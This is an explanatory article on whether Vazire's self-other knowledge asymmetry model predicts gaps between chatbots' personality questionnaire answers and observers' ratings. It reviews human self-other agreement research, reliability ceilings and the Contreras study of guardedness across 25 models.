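# Does the self-other knowledge asymmetry model predict when chatbots' self-reports diverge from observers' ratings?

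## What are self-ratings and observer ratings, and what does it mean for them to agree?

The self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model, published by the psychologist Simine Vazire in 2010, is a theory about who judges someone's personality better, the person or the people around them. According to the model, the answer depends on how visible a trait is in behaviour and how strongly people see it as good or bad to have. Vazire based the model on studies of humans. Researchers have since begun to give chatbots personality questionnaires and compare the answers with outside ratings of the same chatbots. The two often don't match, and if the SOKA model applied to chatbots, it would predict which traits they should differ on.

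Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 language models a questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour. One of its scales measures guardedness, roughly the tendency to refuse doubtful requests and tread carefully. On this scale, the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 placed it 1.98 standard deviations below the average of the 25, while people who read samples of its replies rated it 0.27 standard deviations above the average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick also scored as less guarded by its own answers (−0.32) than by readers' ratings (+1.92).

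When a chatbot's self-rating differs from readers' ratings of it, it isn't clear which to believe. A chatbot's answer to a questionnaire is only more text, which is a reason to favor the readers. But the human score for each model came from only 17 to 57 ratings, spread over 7 to 19 of its replies.

Vazire's *Knowing Others and Being Known* describes a woman called Laura who says she is shy, although her friends and family say she isn't. Vazire guesses that Laura likes company and talks a fair amount but feels anxious while doing so. Laura would then be judging herself by her anxiety, which only she can feel, while her friends judge her by how much she talks. If so, it makes little sense to ask who knows Laura better unless we specify the trait.

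### The Big Five

Most of the research sorts personality into five broad traits, the Big Five. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, by Soto and John, introduced a questionnaire commonly used to measure them. It has sixty short phrases, twelve for each trait.

| Trait | Older name, still common | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | | Is outgoing, sociable |
| Agreeableness | | Is compassionate, has a soft heart |
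| Conscientiousness | | Is dependable, steady |
| Negative emotionality | Neuroticism | Worries a lot |
| Open-mindedness | Openness to experience | Is curious about many different things |

In EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, each phrase completes the sentence "I am someone who...", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). For half the items, agreement indicates less of the trait. Agreeing with "Tends to be quiet", for example, counts against extraversion, so the scorer reverses the answer before averaging. Having equal numbers of both kinds of item cancels out some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

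Laura's answers to the items about herself are a self-report. Her sister's answers to the same items about Laura are an observer rating, which psychologists also call an informant report or a peer rating.

### How a chatbot fills in a questionnaire

A language model begins as a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. A model at this stage is a poor respondent to questionnaires. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) reports that such models, when given questionnaire items, often produced further questions instead of answers. In post-training, the developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgements of its replies, until it reliably answers as an assistant with a typical manner. Users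 then steer it with prompts, which are written instructions and questions. A persona prompt tells the chatbot which personality to show.

To give a chatbot a questionnaire, researchers turn each item into a prompt. Contreras started a new conversation for every item so that no answer could influence the next. In a standing instruction, Contreras told the model that it would read a statement and that there were no right or wrong answers. The prompt then gave the statement and asked the model to rate from 1 to 5 how well the statement described its typical behaviour, replying with only the number. Because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question with a 4 one time and a 3 the next. Contreras therefore asked every question thirty times and took the mean.

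Other researchers stay closer to the human questionnaire. A template in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) opens almost word for word like the BFI-2, with a characteristic that "may or may not apply to you". Such details matter. Gupta and colleagues took three templates from earlier studies, one with lettered options, one with numbered options and one with a bare scale from 1 to 5, and got clearly different personality scores from the same model. Reversing the order of the options also changed the scores. The models they tested, ChatGPT and Llama 2, are old, but a chatbot's self-report always depends on how the questions are asked.

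A chatbot's observers can be people, like the 151 paid raters in Contreras's study, who read whole exchanges and marked one statement per trait. They can also be other language models, called LLM judges. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge reads a dialogue and scores the Big Five from the chatbot's verbal behaviour alone, and is instructed to give a neutral 3 where the evidence is weak. For a trait that seldom shows in conversation, this instruction will pull most chatbots' scores towards the middle of the scale and leave few differences for self-reports to match.

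### Agreement and accuracy

Self-other agreement is the correlation between self-reports and observer ratings across a set of people or chatbots. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example of 200 people and a correlation of .30, where an observer who sorts the people into a high half and a low half will place 130 of them in the same half as they placed themselves. Soto and John compared the self-reports of 184 people with ratings by their peers and found agreement of .69 for extraversion, .63 for negative emotionality, .53 for conscientiousness, .51 for agreeableness and .42 for open-mindedness.

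None of these numbers measures accuracy. The accuracy of a rating is its correlation with a criterion, which is a measure of the trait that depends on neither the self-report nor the observer rating. For example, Vazire suggests asking a man who says he gets anxious easily to give a two-minute speech about his own body, and counting how often a woman who calls herself cooperative interrupts in a heated discussion.

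Agreement and accuracy are connected by a simple rule. Suppose for now that the criterion is perfect. Every rating is then part trait and part error. If the errors in the self-report have nothing to do with the errors in the observer rating, the trait is the only thing the two have in common, and

self-other agreement = self accuracy × observer accuracy.

If people judge themselves with an accuracy of .5 and their friends judge them with an accuracy of .4, the two sets of judgments will correlate at .20, the product of the two accuracies. This rule is ordinary statistics and isn't specific to personality. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* tests it by simulating two prediction methods that correlate with the truth at .9 and .8, each with its own random noise. On average, the two methods correlate with each other at .72.

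The rule implies that imperfect judges agree with each other less than either of them agrees with the truth. Two moderately good judges should produce an agreement of .20, so a value that low is not a sign of failure.

We also can't work out the two accuracies from the agreement alone. Agreement of .20 could come from a self accuracy of .5 and an observer accuracy of .4, from .9 and .22, or from either pair reversed. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) lists four conditions for a strong correlation between self-ratings and observer ratings: the trait must show in behaviour, the observers must read that behaviour correctly, the self-perception must match the trait, and both questionnaires must measure with little error. If any of these fails, agreement drops, and we can't tell from the drop which one failed. So when Claude and the readers rate Claude's guardedness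 differently, the gap is not, by itself, stronger evidence against Claude's self-report than against the readers' ratings.

High agreement can also mislead, because raters' errors are often correlated. If the accuracies stay at .5 and .4 but the two raters' errors correlate at .3, perhaps because both rely on the same stereotype, agreement rises from .20 to about .44 even though neither rater is more accurate. Something similar seems to have happened among observers in an experiment by Blackman and Funder, described in the textbook chapter. Judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then described one of the speakers. With more viewing, agreement between judges barely changed, from .24 to .26, while their agreement with the speakers' self-descriptions rose from .21 to .27. The chapter's explanation is that first impressions rest on stereotypes the judges share,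 so they can agree while being largely wrong. With chatbots, this is most concerning when one language model rates another, since the two may have learned from much the same text.

A third measure helps if its errors are independent of the other two. *Validity of self-reported sleep duration in the Cancer Prevention Study–3* uses the method of triads to judge a survey, a device and a diary against each other, without a perfect record of anyone's sleep. In a hypothetical personality example, self-report correlates at .20 with observer rating and .30 with recorded behaviour, and those two correlate at .24 with each other. We can estimate how closely the self-report follows the trait itself by multiplying its two correlations, dividing by the remaining one and taking the square root, which gives √(.20 × .30 / .24) = .5. The same calculation gives .4 for the observer rating and .6 for the recorded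 behaviour.

The example also shows the effect of an imperfect criterion, and every real criterion is imperfect. Measured against recorded behaviour, the two raters score .30 and .24, well below their true .5 and .4, because noise in the criterion multiplies both by .6. Since both shrink by the same factor, the more accurate rater still scores higher. Researchers can therefore still test the SOKA model, which predicts which rater is more accurate.

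### Order and level

The correlation between self-ratings and observer ratings doesn't show whether their averages match. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* points out that adding a full point to every self-rating leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, if four chatbots rate their own agreeableness at 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 and 4.2, and observers rate it at 3.3, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.7, the correlation is 1 even though every self-rating is 1.5 points higher. If the observers had instead given 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8, the averages would be equal but the correlation would be −1.

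Studies have found agreement on the average level of a trait without close agreement on who has more of it, and the reverse. Möricke, Buitelaar and Rommelse (2015), in *Do We Need Multiple Informants When Assessing Autistic Traits?*, asked both parents of 124 preschoolers about their child. Mothers and fathers agreed acceptably on the average level of autistic traits but only fairly on which children had more of them. Vazire found the opposite pattern in close others' judgements of intelligence and attractiveness. Friends and relatives gave generous ratings, often higher than people gave themselves, but still ranked smarter people above less smart ones. The self-ratings were almost unrelated to reality. Vanity does not explain this, since some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. The meta-analysis *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which covered 152 samples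 and some 33,000 people, found that the average self-report and the average informant report differed by a negligible 0.04 standard deviations. Only strangers gave noticeably different averages.

The SOKA model concerns whether self-ratings and observer ratings rank individuals in the same order. This matters for chatbots because post-training might well push all of them towards flattering self-descriptions. If it shifted all their self-ratings equally, the ratings would be too flattering but would still rank the chatbots just as accurately. The ranking would suffer if the shift differed between chatbots, or if it were so large that they all gave themselves the top rating and could no longer be ranked.

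### Reliability and its ceiling

Some disagreement comes from measurement error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences rather than error. One way to estimate it is to measure twice and correlate the results. When Soto and John had students retake the BFI-2 after eight weeks, the two sets of extraversion scores correlated at .84.

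Noise limits how strongly any two measures can correlate, even if they capture exactly the same trait. The ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. On guardedness, Contreras found a correlation of .975 between the models' scores from their first fifteen runs and those from their last fifteen. Randomly splitting each model's human ratings into two halves and comparing them gave a lower reliability of .62. The ceiling is therefore √(.975 × .62), or about .78. Even if every model had described itself perfectly, we could not expect the models' answers to correlate with these ratings more strongly than that.

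The ceiling differs from trait to trait. For deference, a chatbot's tendency to withhold its own judgement, the reliabilities were .965 and .31, so the ceiling is .55. An observed correlation of .40 would be nearly three quarters of the possible maximum for deference but only about half of it for guardedness. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. A test of the SOKA model needs a correction like this because the model predicts differences in agreement between traits, and uneven noise alone can produce such differences.

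It is easy for a chatbot to be reliable, since it has no moods and does not remember the last time it answered. A model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times is perfectly reliable. Its consistency may not hold when the format changes. When Contreras presented the same candidate traits as short scenarios with four possible responses, the resulting ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the ranking from the agree-or-disagree items.

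## What does Vazire's model say?

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) tested the SOKA model's two predictions about accuracy on 165 people. People should judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on traits low in observability, which barely show in visible behaviour. Vazire's example is neuroticism. Others should judge more accurately on traits high in evaluativeness, which most people see as clearly good or bad to have. Vazire's example is intellect, which covers intelligence and creativity.

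### What came before

Both trait properties go back to earlier work on agreement between raters. In 1993 the psychologists Oliver John and Richard Robins found that raters agreed more about observable traits and less about evaluative ones. For neutral traits, agreement between a person's self-rating and a peer's rating was about as high as agreement between two peers, but for evaluative traits it was lower.

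This doesn't show that people are wrong about their own evaluative traits, since peers can also agree because they share a stereotype. Testing that required comparing self-ratings and peer ratings with a criterion.

The psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model is a theory of how people judge personality correctly. According to W. W. Norton's *Wrapping It Up*, a chapter summary from Funder's textbook, accuracy depends on the relevance, availability, detection and utilisation of cues in behaviour. Suppose Paul is anxious and his colleague Nadia wants to judge how anxious he is. Paul first has to do something that his anxiety causes, such as fidgeting before a presentation (relevance). He has to do it where Nadia can see it (availability), and she has to notice it (detection). Finally, she has to attribute it to nerves rather than coffee (utilisation).

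Funder treats accuracy as the product of the four steps, so complete failure at any one of them leaves no accuracy. Modest losses also compound. If each step works at .8 of its full strength, the product is only about .41.

Strangers are bad at judging neuroticism. *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance* attributes this to the situations in which they usually meet people, which give an anxious person little reason to act anxiously. The researchers filmed fifty people in a socially stressful situation and in three less relevant ones, and four separate groups of strangers judged them from the films. The researchers measured accuracy against a combination of self-reports and informant reports. That is reasonable for a study of strangers, but it can't show whether people judge their own neuroticism better than their friends do.

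The same steps apply when Paul judges himself. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* points out that self-knowledge also requires the relevant behaviour and feelings to occur, so a man who has never spoken in public has little evidence of how he would react. But once Paul has been anxious a few times, he has an advantage over Nadia in the first three steps. He feels tense even on days when he does nothing unusual, the feeling is there whether or not he has company, and it is hard to miss.

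Paul's weak point is utilisation. When he calls himself anxious, he means that he is more anxious than most people, but he has never felt anyone else's anxiety. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises this objection in a comment on Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Perhaps most people feel that they are unusually nervous about public speaking. If so, an observer who has watched many speakers could judge how nervous each one is better than the speakers themselves. Vazire accepts that traits are comparative and that knowing yourself requires knowing what other people are like.

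### Why hard-to-see traits should favour the self

Vazire supports the first prediction mostly by comparing the evidence available to people and to their friends. People know their own fears, hopes and preferences, and remember how long it took them to get over their first heartbreak. Friends have to infer such things from what a person says and does. Vazire adds in Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) that people can mask their feelings, which deprives friends of even that evidence.

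The inner evidence is imperfect. In her essay, Vazire notes that people misread their own emotional reactions, misremember their past and have insecurities they are unaware of. The prediction still holds as long as friends are less accurate.

Some of the prediction also follows from what the trait words mean. On Vazire's account, a woman who feels extraordinarily proud of who she is has high self-esteem, whatever her friends think, so people are the authority on their own self-esteem partly by definition. By contrast, a joke isn't funny if nobody laughs, however good the comedian thinks it is. Finding that people are also the better judges of their own anxiety would be more informative, because anxiety shows in shaking hands and in what people avoid, as well as in how they feel.

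Vazire has given two different answers on how well we know our own traits when they are easy to see and nobody minds having them, as with talkativeness. In the essay, Vazire argues that people who know us well are better placed to judge our overt behaviour, because we find it hard to see objectively. The example is bullies, who focus on their insecurity and their wish to be admired, and so don't notice how nastily they behave. In a later grant report on Grantome, a database of research funding, Vazire says instead that people should know themselves well on neutral traits, such as being talkative or assertive. The bully example may be a poor guide to neutral traits, because bullying is highly undesirable.

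### Why evaluative traits should favour others

The second prediction is about motive. Vazire argues that life goes very differently for people who are intelligent or attractive than for people who aren't, so we have a lot at stake when we judge ourselves on these traits. We have much less at stake when we judge a friend, so it is not very threatening to admit that a friend isn't brilliant.

More evidence doesn't seem to help us judge ourselves. We see ourselves in the mirror every day, but Vazire says that after five minutes of looking we still have no idea whether we are attractive, while five minutes with photographs of somebody else would give us a clear and confident impression.

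Vazire and Carlson also attribute some blind spots to a lack of information and others to motivated distortion. The difference affects whether more information helps. A video of last week's meeting might teach a man how much he talks, but if he badly needs to believe that he is clever, he can interpret the same video as further evidence that he is.

The argument assumes that observers have less at stake than the person does, which is plausible for friends but not for everyone. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, Vazire says that researchers have mostly stopped collecting ratings from parents because the ratings are useless, since all parents describe their own child as brilliant, beautiful and charming. So "others" in the second prediction can't include everyone who knows the person well.

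### The four combinations

A trait can be easy or hard to see, and it can be neutral or evaluative, which gives four combinations.

| Observability | Evaluativeness | Example | Who should judge better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Anxious | The person |
| High | Low | Talkative | About equal, or people who know the person well |
| High | High | Funny | Others |
| Low | High | Insecure | Not the person; perhaps those closest to them |

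The two predictions conflict in the last row. When the philosopher Anna Alexandrova asked Vazire about this in the comments on the essay, Vazire replied that if a trait is both internal and evaluative, its evaluativeness matters more and self-knowledge suffers. But strangers and even friends also find such traits hard to detect, so the best judge is probably someone very close, such as a spouse.

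This reply resolves the contradiction, but it shows how much the model's predictions depend on how each trait is classified. Vazire counts insecurity as internal and evaluative, so the model predicts that people will judge it badly in themselves. Yet the same essay lists self-esteem, nearly the opposite of insecurity, among the internal traits that people judge well in themselves. Intelligence is even harder to classify. Vazire's reply lists it among the internal traits that friends have trouble detecting, but W. W. Norton describes a study in which people could judge intelligence with some accuracy after observing someone for five seconds, while neuroticism took at least several minutes. If researchers can decide whether a trait was internal or evaluative after seeing the results, the model can explain almost any result. They need people who don't know the accuracy results to rate traits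 on both properties beforehand.

Another philosopher, John Doris, doubted that many traits belong in the neutral half of the table. He thought of "absent-minded" as a neutral trait, but reconsidered when he remembered the people who had waited for him at missed appointments. Vazire agreed that a great many traits are evaluative and that this makes for a "rather giant blind spot". This doesn't refute the model, because some traits are still more evaluative than others. Most people would prefer not to be anxious, for example, but many of them would think it worse to be stupid. But the model becomes a claim about degrees, so a study needs traits that differ enough in how evaluative they are to show an effect.

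### The 2010 study

Vazire tested the model with 165 participants, who rated themselves on 40 traits. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each participant. The criterion for each trait came from laboratory tasks.

To measure anxiety, Vazire used the two-minute speech about one's own body, a version of the standard Trier social stress test. Participants gave the speech on camera in a cramped room. A stern-looking experimenter told them that experts would evaluate it and that skill at public speaking predicts success at work and in relationships. Coders later watched the videos and recorded signs of nervousness, such as fidgety hand and mouth movements.

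Participants also joined a group discussion without an appointed leader, so that the researchers could see who took charge. An IQ test measured intelligence. Vazire also measured talkativeness, self-esteem and creativity in the laboratory.

Accuracy differed by type of trait. Self-ratings of anxiety and self-esteem were more accurate than ratings by friends or strangers. All three kinds of rating were about equally accurate for talkativeness and assertiveness, which are part of extraversion. Friends' ratings of intelligence and creativity were more accurate than self-ratings.

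Friends judged extraversion no more accurately than people judged themselves. This result decides between Vazire's two answers about visible, neutral traits, because it suggests that people are not especially blind to their own behaviour when the trait is neutral. Strangers did as well as friends, which makes sense if a trait like talkativeness is obvious within minutes of meeting someone.

People predicted their own outward signs of anxiety better than their friends did. This result is stronger because the coders counted only visible movements, so the criterion did not favour the participants' private knowledge. The friends' problem may again have been what Funder calls relevance, since few of them are likely to have seen participants talk about their bodies to a hostile stranger.

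Schwitzgebel suspects a different explanation. The participants described themselves before doing the tasks, so the description may have influenced their behaviour. Someone who has just ticked "anxious" has less reason to hide their nerves during the speech, and may want to act consistently with the answer. Claiming to be clever can't raise an IQ score in the same way. This would make self-ratings look accurate for anxiety but not for intelligence, which is the pattern the SOKA model predicts.

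The objection is a good one, but it doesn't fit all of the data. People can control how much they talk in a group at least as easily as they can control trembling hands. If self-fulfilling answers were the main cause, self-ratings should also have been more accurate than the other ratings on talkativeness, and they weren't. Schwitzgebel also concedes that the opposite order is no better, because people who do the tasks first can base their self-descriptions on how the tasks went.

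The evidence for the second prediction has a more basic weakness. Intelligence is more evaluative than talkativeness, but it is also an ability rather than a habit, and its criterion was a test with right and wrong answers. People may misjudge their abilities for reasons unrelated to pride. For instance, they seldom find out how others would have done on the same problems. Isolating evaluativeness would require comparing similar kinds of behaviour that differ mainly in how desirable they are. Vazire, who calls the 2010 evidence preliminary in the grant report, designed the later project to make this kind of comparison. It used audio recorders worn in daily life to compare neutral behaviour, such as talking, with evaluative behaviour, such as bragging.

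An earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl also used such recorders, and its results don't fit the model neatly. The recorders switched on and off at regular intervals for four days, and the researchers compared the recorded behaviour with ratings by participants and by people close to them. Overall, the two kinds of rating were about equally accurate. Participants were better at judging how much they argued, and the others were better at judging how often the participants attended class. Arguing is easy to hear and not especially flattering, so the SOKA model would not have predicted that people judge their own arguing better than others do.

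### Scattered self-ratings

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire calls the self-ratings on evaluative traits "all over the place". The friends' ratings were flattering but more accurate.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Five people take an intelligence test, and we convert their results to a seven-point scale. The five then rate themselves on this scale, and their friends rate them too.

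| Person | Test result | Friends' rating | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Ella | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5.8** | **4** |
| **Correlation with test** | | **.94** | **.10** |

The five people's self-ratings are exactly right on average, while their friends overrate every one of them. The friends' ratings are also further off, by an average of 1.8 points against 1.6 for the self-ratings. But the friends are the better guide to who is brightest, because their ratings keep the five in the correct order and the scatter in the self-ratings does not. The friends and relatives in Vazire's research also had illusions, but the essay describes these as "proportional to their loved ones' actual qualities", unlike those of the parents who all call their own child brilliant.

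Errors in both directions don't need a separate psychological explanation. If people's self-ratings have almost nothing to do with their intelligence, the brightest will mostly underrate themselves and the least bright will mostly overrate themselves, because both groups are choosing from the same range of numbers. The scatter shows that self-ratings carry little information about intelligence, but it doesn't show why.

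Vazire's explanation is that people find it hard to be objective about such traits, and that their motives can bias them in either direction. Some people overrate themselves to protect their pride, while others are too hard on themselves. Vazire's dissertation, *The person from the inside and outside*, supports at least the claim that people don't generally flatter themselves. People saw themselves more negatively than others saw them, and were more aware of their negative traits than of their positive ones.

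Ignorance could produce the same scatter. People who can't tell how clever they are have to guess, and some will guess too high and others too low. Vazire's remark about the mirror fits this explanation fairly well, since it describes people who don't know whether they are attractive, not people who have convinced themselves that they are. But if ignorance were the whole problem, telling people how others see them should help. Vazire's group gave people small amounts of this feedback, and their views of themselves hardly changed.

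## How well does the model fit people?

Most people think they know their own behaviour better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviours, such as reading, arguing and talking on the phone. The residents rated how accurately people can predict how much they themselves do each one, and how much others they know well do it. The residents expected people to be clearly more accurate about themselves for every behaviour except laughing.

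### Four days of sound

Vazire and Mehl then tested this belief on 80 students, using the audio recorders described earlier. Each student wore one from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the student couldn't tell when it was running. This gave about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants listened to them and noted what the student was doing. The criterion for each behaviour was the percentage of recordings in which it occurred.

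Before wearing the recorder, the students rated how much they did each thing compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, rated them on the same items. The recorders captured 20 of the behaviours well enough to analyse. The table shows how accurate both kinds of rating were for some of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Self-ratings | Others' ratings |
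|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Laughing | .23 | .25 |
| Crying | .18 | .16 |
| Spending time with others | .14 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| **Average of all 20** | **.26** | **.26** |

Overall, the self-ratings and the others' ratings predicted behaviour equally well. Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable, which may have favoured the others, but a single friend's ratings did almost as well (.23). Each side also knew things that the other didn't. Adding the others' ratings to the self-ratings significantly improved the prediction for 7 of the 20 behaviours, and adding the self-ratings to the others' ratings also improved it for 7. This supports the general idea of an asymmetry, though it doesn't show that observability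 and evaluativeness explain it.

The results for single behaviours are less reliable. The two accuracies differed significantly for only three of the 20 behaviours, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. The students were better at judging their own arguing, and the others were better at judging class attendance and one-on-one conversation. The arguing result fits the SOKA model worst, but arguing occurred in only 0.2% of recordings, less than one recording per student on average. The class attendance result is based on more data, and it fits the second prediction if we count skipping class as undesirable.

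In a footnote, Vazire and Mehl report something close to a direct test of the model. Eight research assistants rated how desirable and how observable each behaviour was, and Vazire and Mehl checked whether these ratings predicted accuracy. Observability did not significantly predict accuracy, but this is weak evidence against the model because a microphone can pick up all the behaviours studied. Others were more accurate about more desirable behaviours, whereas the model predicts that others do better on behaviours far from neutral in either direction, including undesirable ones. Vazire and Mehl call these analyses inconclusive because they covered too few behaviours.

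Some of the error behind the .26 accuracy must come from the recordings, which covered only four days. The students' ratings correlated with the others' ratings at .38 on average. Applied to these averages, the method of triads gives an accuracy of about .62 for both kinds of rating and only .42 for the recordings. The .62 is probably too high, since students and their friends talk to each other and are likely to share some mistakes.

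### What can serve as a criterion?

In the earlier work that Vazire and Mehl review, whether people judged themselves better than others did depended largely on the criterion. When the criterion was behaviour in a laboratory, others did at least as well. In one study, informants' ratings correlated with coded behaviour at .44 on average, compared with .28 for self-ratings. In another, strangers who had seen people only briefly predicted their extraverted behaviour at .65, compared with .39 for self-ratings.

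Self-ratings predicted people's own reports of their daily lives better than informants' ratings did. Spain, Eaton and Funder asked people to report their emotions as they went about their day. Self-ratings of neuroticism were the better predictor of negative emotions, and self-ratings of extraversion were the better predictor of positive emotions.

The self-ratings and the criterion came from the same people, which weakens this evidence for the first prediction, that people judge their own barely visible traits better than others do. A man who thinks of himself as a worrier may report a lot of worry in both a questionnaire and a diary, whether or not he worries more than other people. His self-image would then make the two reports agree regardless of their accuracy, but it would not give his friends' ratings the same advantage.

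This problem may have no complete solution for inner traits. Vazire and Mehl argue that some inner experiences are by definition impossible to measure without self-reports. Researchers can instead measure outward signs, as Vazire did by having coders count nervous movements during a speech. That removes the bias towards the self, but it measures only the anxiety that others can see. A terrified woman who hides it well would get a low score, so her accurate self-rating would count as a mistake.

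Of the recorded behaviours, crying comes closest to being an outward sign of an inner trait, and the students had no real advantage on it (.18 against .16). But crying occurred in only 0.1% of recordings, so both numbers are weak evidence.

Outside criteria could also favour the observers, because the person who codes a recording is an observer too. Vazire and Mehl reply that a friend sums up years of acquaintance in one number, much as people do when they rate themselves, while a coder only notes whether somebody is laughing in a 30-second clip. This reply is convincing for laughter and phone calls, but less so when the criterion is itself somebody's overall opinion, such as a manager's evaluation of an employee.

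### Agreement trait by trait

Far more studies have measured agreement than accuracy. Connelly and Ones combined 263 samples totaling about 44,000 people. The table gives the average correlation between self-ratings and a single observer's ratings. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Trait | Self and family member | Self and friend | Self and stranger | Self and any observer | Self and any observer, corrected | Two friends of the same person |
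|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .22 | .41 | .51 | .46 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .13 | .37 | .50 | .37 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .08 | .34 | .43 | .38 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .12 | .34 | .45 | .43 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .09 | .29 | .39 | .34 |

The corrected column estimates what agreement would be if people gave the same answers every time they filled in the questionnaire. The last column shows how well two friends agree about the same person, so it doesn't involve self-ratings.

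*The convergent validity between self and observer ratings of personality* (Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran, 2007), an earlier and smaller meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. In Connelly and Ones's summary of it, close relatives generally agreed with the self-ratings more than peers did, and strangers agreed much less. After correction, strangers' agreement was .39 for extraversion and .34 for conscientiousness, but only .08 for emotional stability and −.01 for agreeableness.

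Other studies have found much higher agreement. Soto and John found .69 for extraversion. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected informant reports on 921 people and found agreement between .63 and .72 for every Big Five trait except openness. So agreement depends on the questionnaire and on who takes part. The order of the traits also varies, with agreeableness last in the table and openness last in Soto and John's data.

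#### Observability depends on the observer

The figures for strangers fit the idea that observability matters. Strangers' ratings agree most with self-ratings on extraversion, which shows in almost any conversation, and least on emotional stability. Closeness also improves agreement most when the trait is hard to see. Family members' agreement is about five times that of strangers for emotional stability, but only about twice for extraversion.

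Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy affects how well observers' ratings agree with self-ratings more than the amount of contact does, because people don't tell everyone about their worries. Colleagues may spend forty hours a week together, yet their agreement with self-ratings of emotional stability is only .14, not far above that of strangers. The same seems to hold among people who live together. On openness, roommates reach a corrected agreement of .60 and people who only share a dormitory or house reach .15, although roommates may have chosen to live with a friend.

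Parents have known the person longest, but their corrected agreement on extraversion is also surprisingly low, at .45 against .63 for spouses. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents seldom see their children among friends, may view them too favourably, and may still describe them as they were in childhood.

Observability is less simple than the SOKA model's table of traits suggests, because it depends on how well the observer knows the person. A trait that strangers can't see may be fairly obvious to a spouse, so the person's advantage in judging it should shrink as the observer knows them better. A study that finds people judge a trait in themselves better than their friends do doesn't show that they would also judge it better than their spouses.

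We can't tell from the agreement between self-ratings and observers' ratings how much closeness improves accuracy. A woman who has spent twenty years hearing her husband call himself nervous may rate him as nervous because he says so. Connelly and Ones mention that intimacy could pull observers towards the person's own mistakes. Agreement would then rise while the observers' accuracy stayed the same or fell.

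#### Is agreeableness a blind spot?

Agreeableness is usually considered the most evaluative of the five traits, along with the intellectual side of openness. It also has the lowest self-other agreement in the table. This seems to support the second prediction, because people who can't judge their own kindness objectively should disagree with their friends about it.

The last column suggests another explanation. Two friends of the same person also agree less about agreeableness than about any other trait, and self-ratings can't be the reason because neither friend is rating themselves. If people were especially bad at judging their own agreeableness, a person and a friend should agree much less than two friends do. The gap is only .05 (.34 against .29), and it is .06 for extraversion, the least evaluative trait. John and Robins found in 1993 that such a gap appears for evaluative traits but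 not for neutral ones, but these averages don't show that difference.

Connelly and Ones think the disagreement comes mainly from the observers. How agreeable we find someone depends partly on how much we like them, and a person's friends don't all like them equally. Connelly and Ones estimate how well self-ratings would agree with the combined ratings of very many observers, whose personal preferences would cancel out. By this estimate, agreement is almost as high for agreeableness as for extraversion (.71 against .77).

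The comparison is rough because the two kinds of agreement come from partly different samples. The Big Five traits are also too broad to test the model precisely. Openness, for example, combines intellect, which people care about a great deal, with things like a taste for art, which is closer to neutral. Narrower traits might still show a blind spot. But the low agreement on agreeableness is very little evidence for the model, even though it looks like good evidence at first.

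Average ratings don't show much vanity either. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* found almost no difference between the average self-report and the average informant report, which counts against a general tendency to flatter oneself. But friends and relatives may flatter people as much as people flatter themselves, so both sets of ratings could still be too favorable. In the recorder study, where 4 meant "like the average person", students rated their own laughing at 5.41 on average, and the people close to them rated it at 5.24. Both groups apparently believed that most of these students laughed more than average.

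### Predicting grades and job performance

Connelly and Ones also compared how well self-ratings and observers' ratings predict practical outcomes. The figures below are correlations with job performance, corrected for measurement error in job performance but not in the personality ratings.

| Trait | One observer | Self |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .20 |
| Openness | .22 | .04 |
| Emotional stability | .17 | .11 |
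| Agreeableness | .17 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .11 |

Observers did clearly better on conscientiousness and openness. Their lead on emotional stability and agreeableness was small enough to be due to chance, and they had no lead on extraversion. Observers' ratings of conscientiousness also predicted school and university grades better (.41) than self-ratings did (.25 and .18 in two separate meta-analyses).

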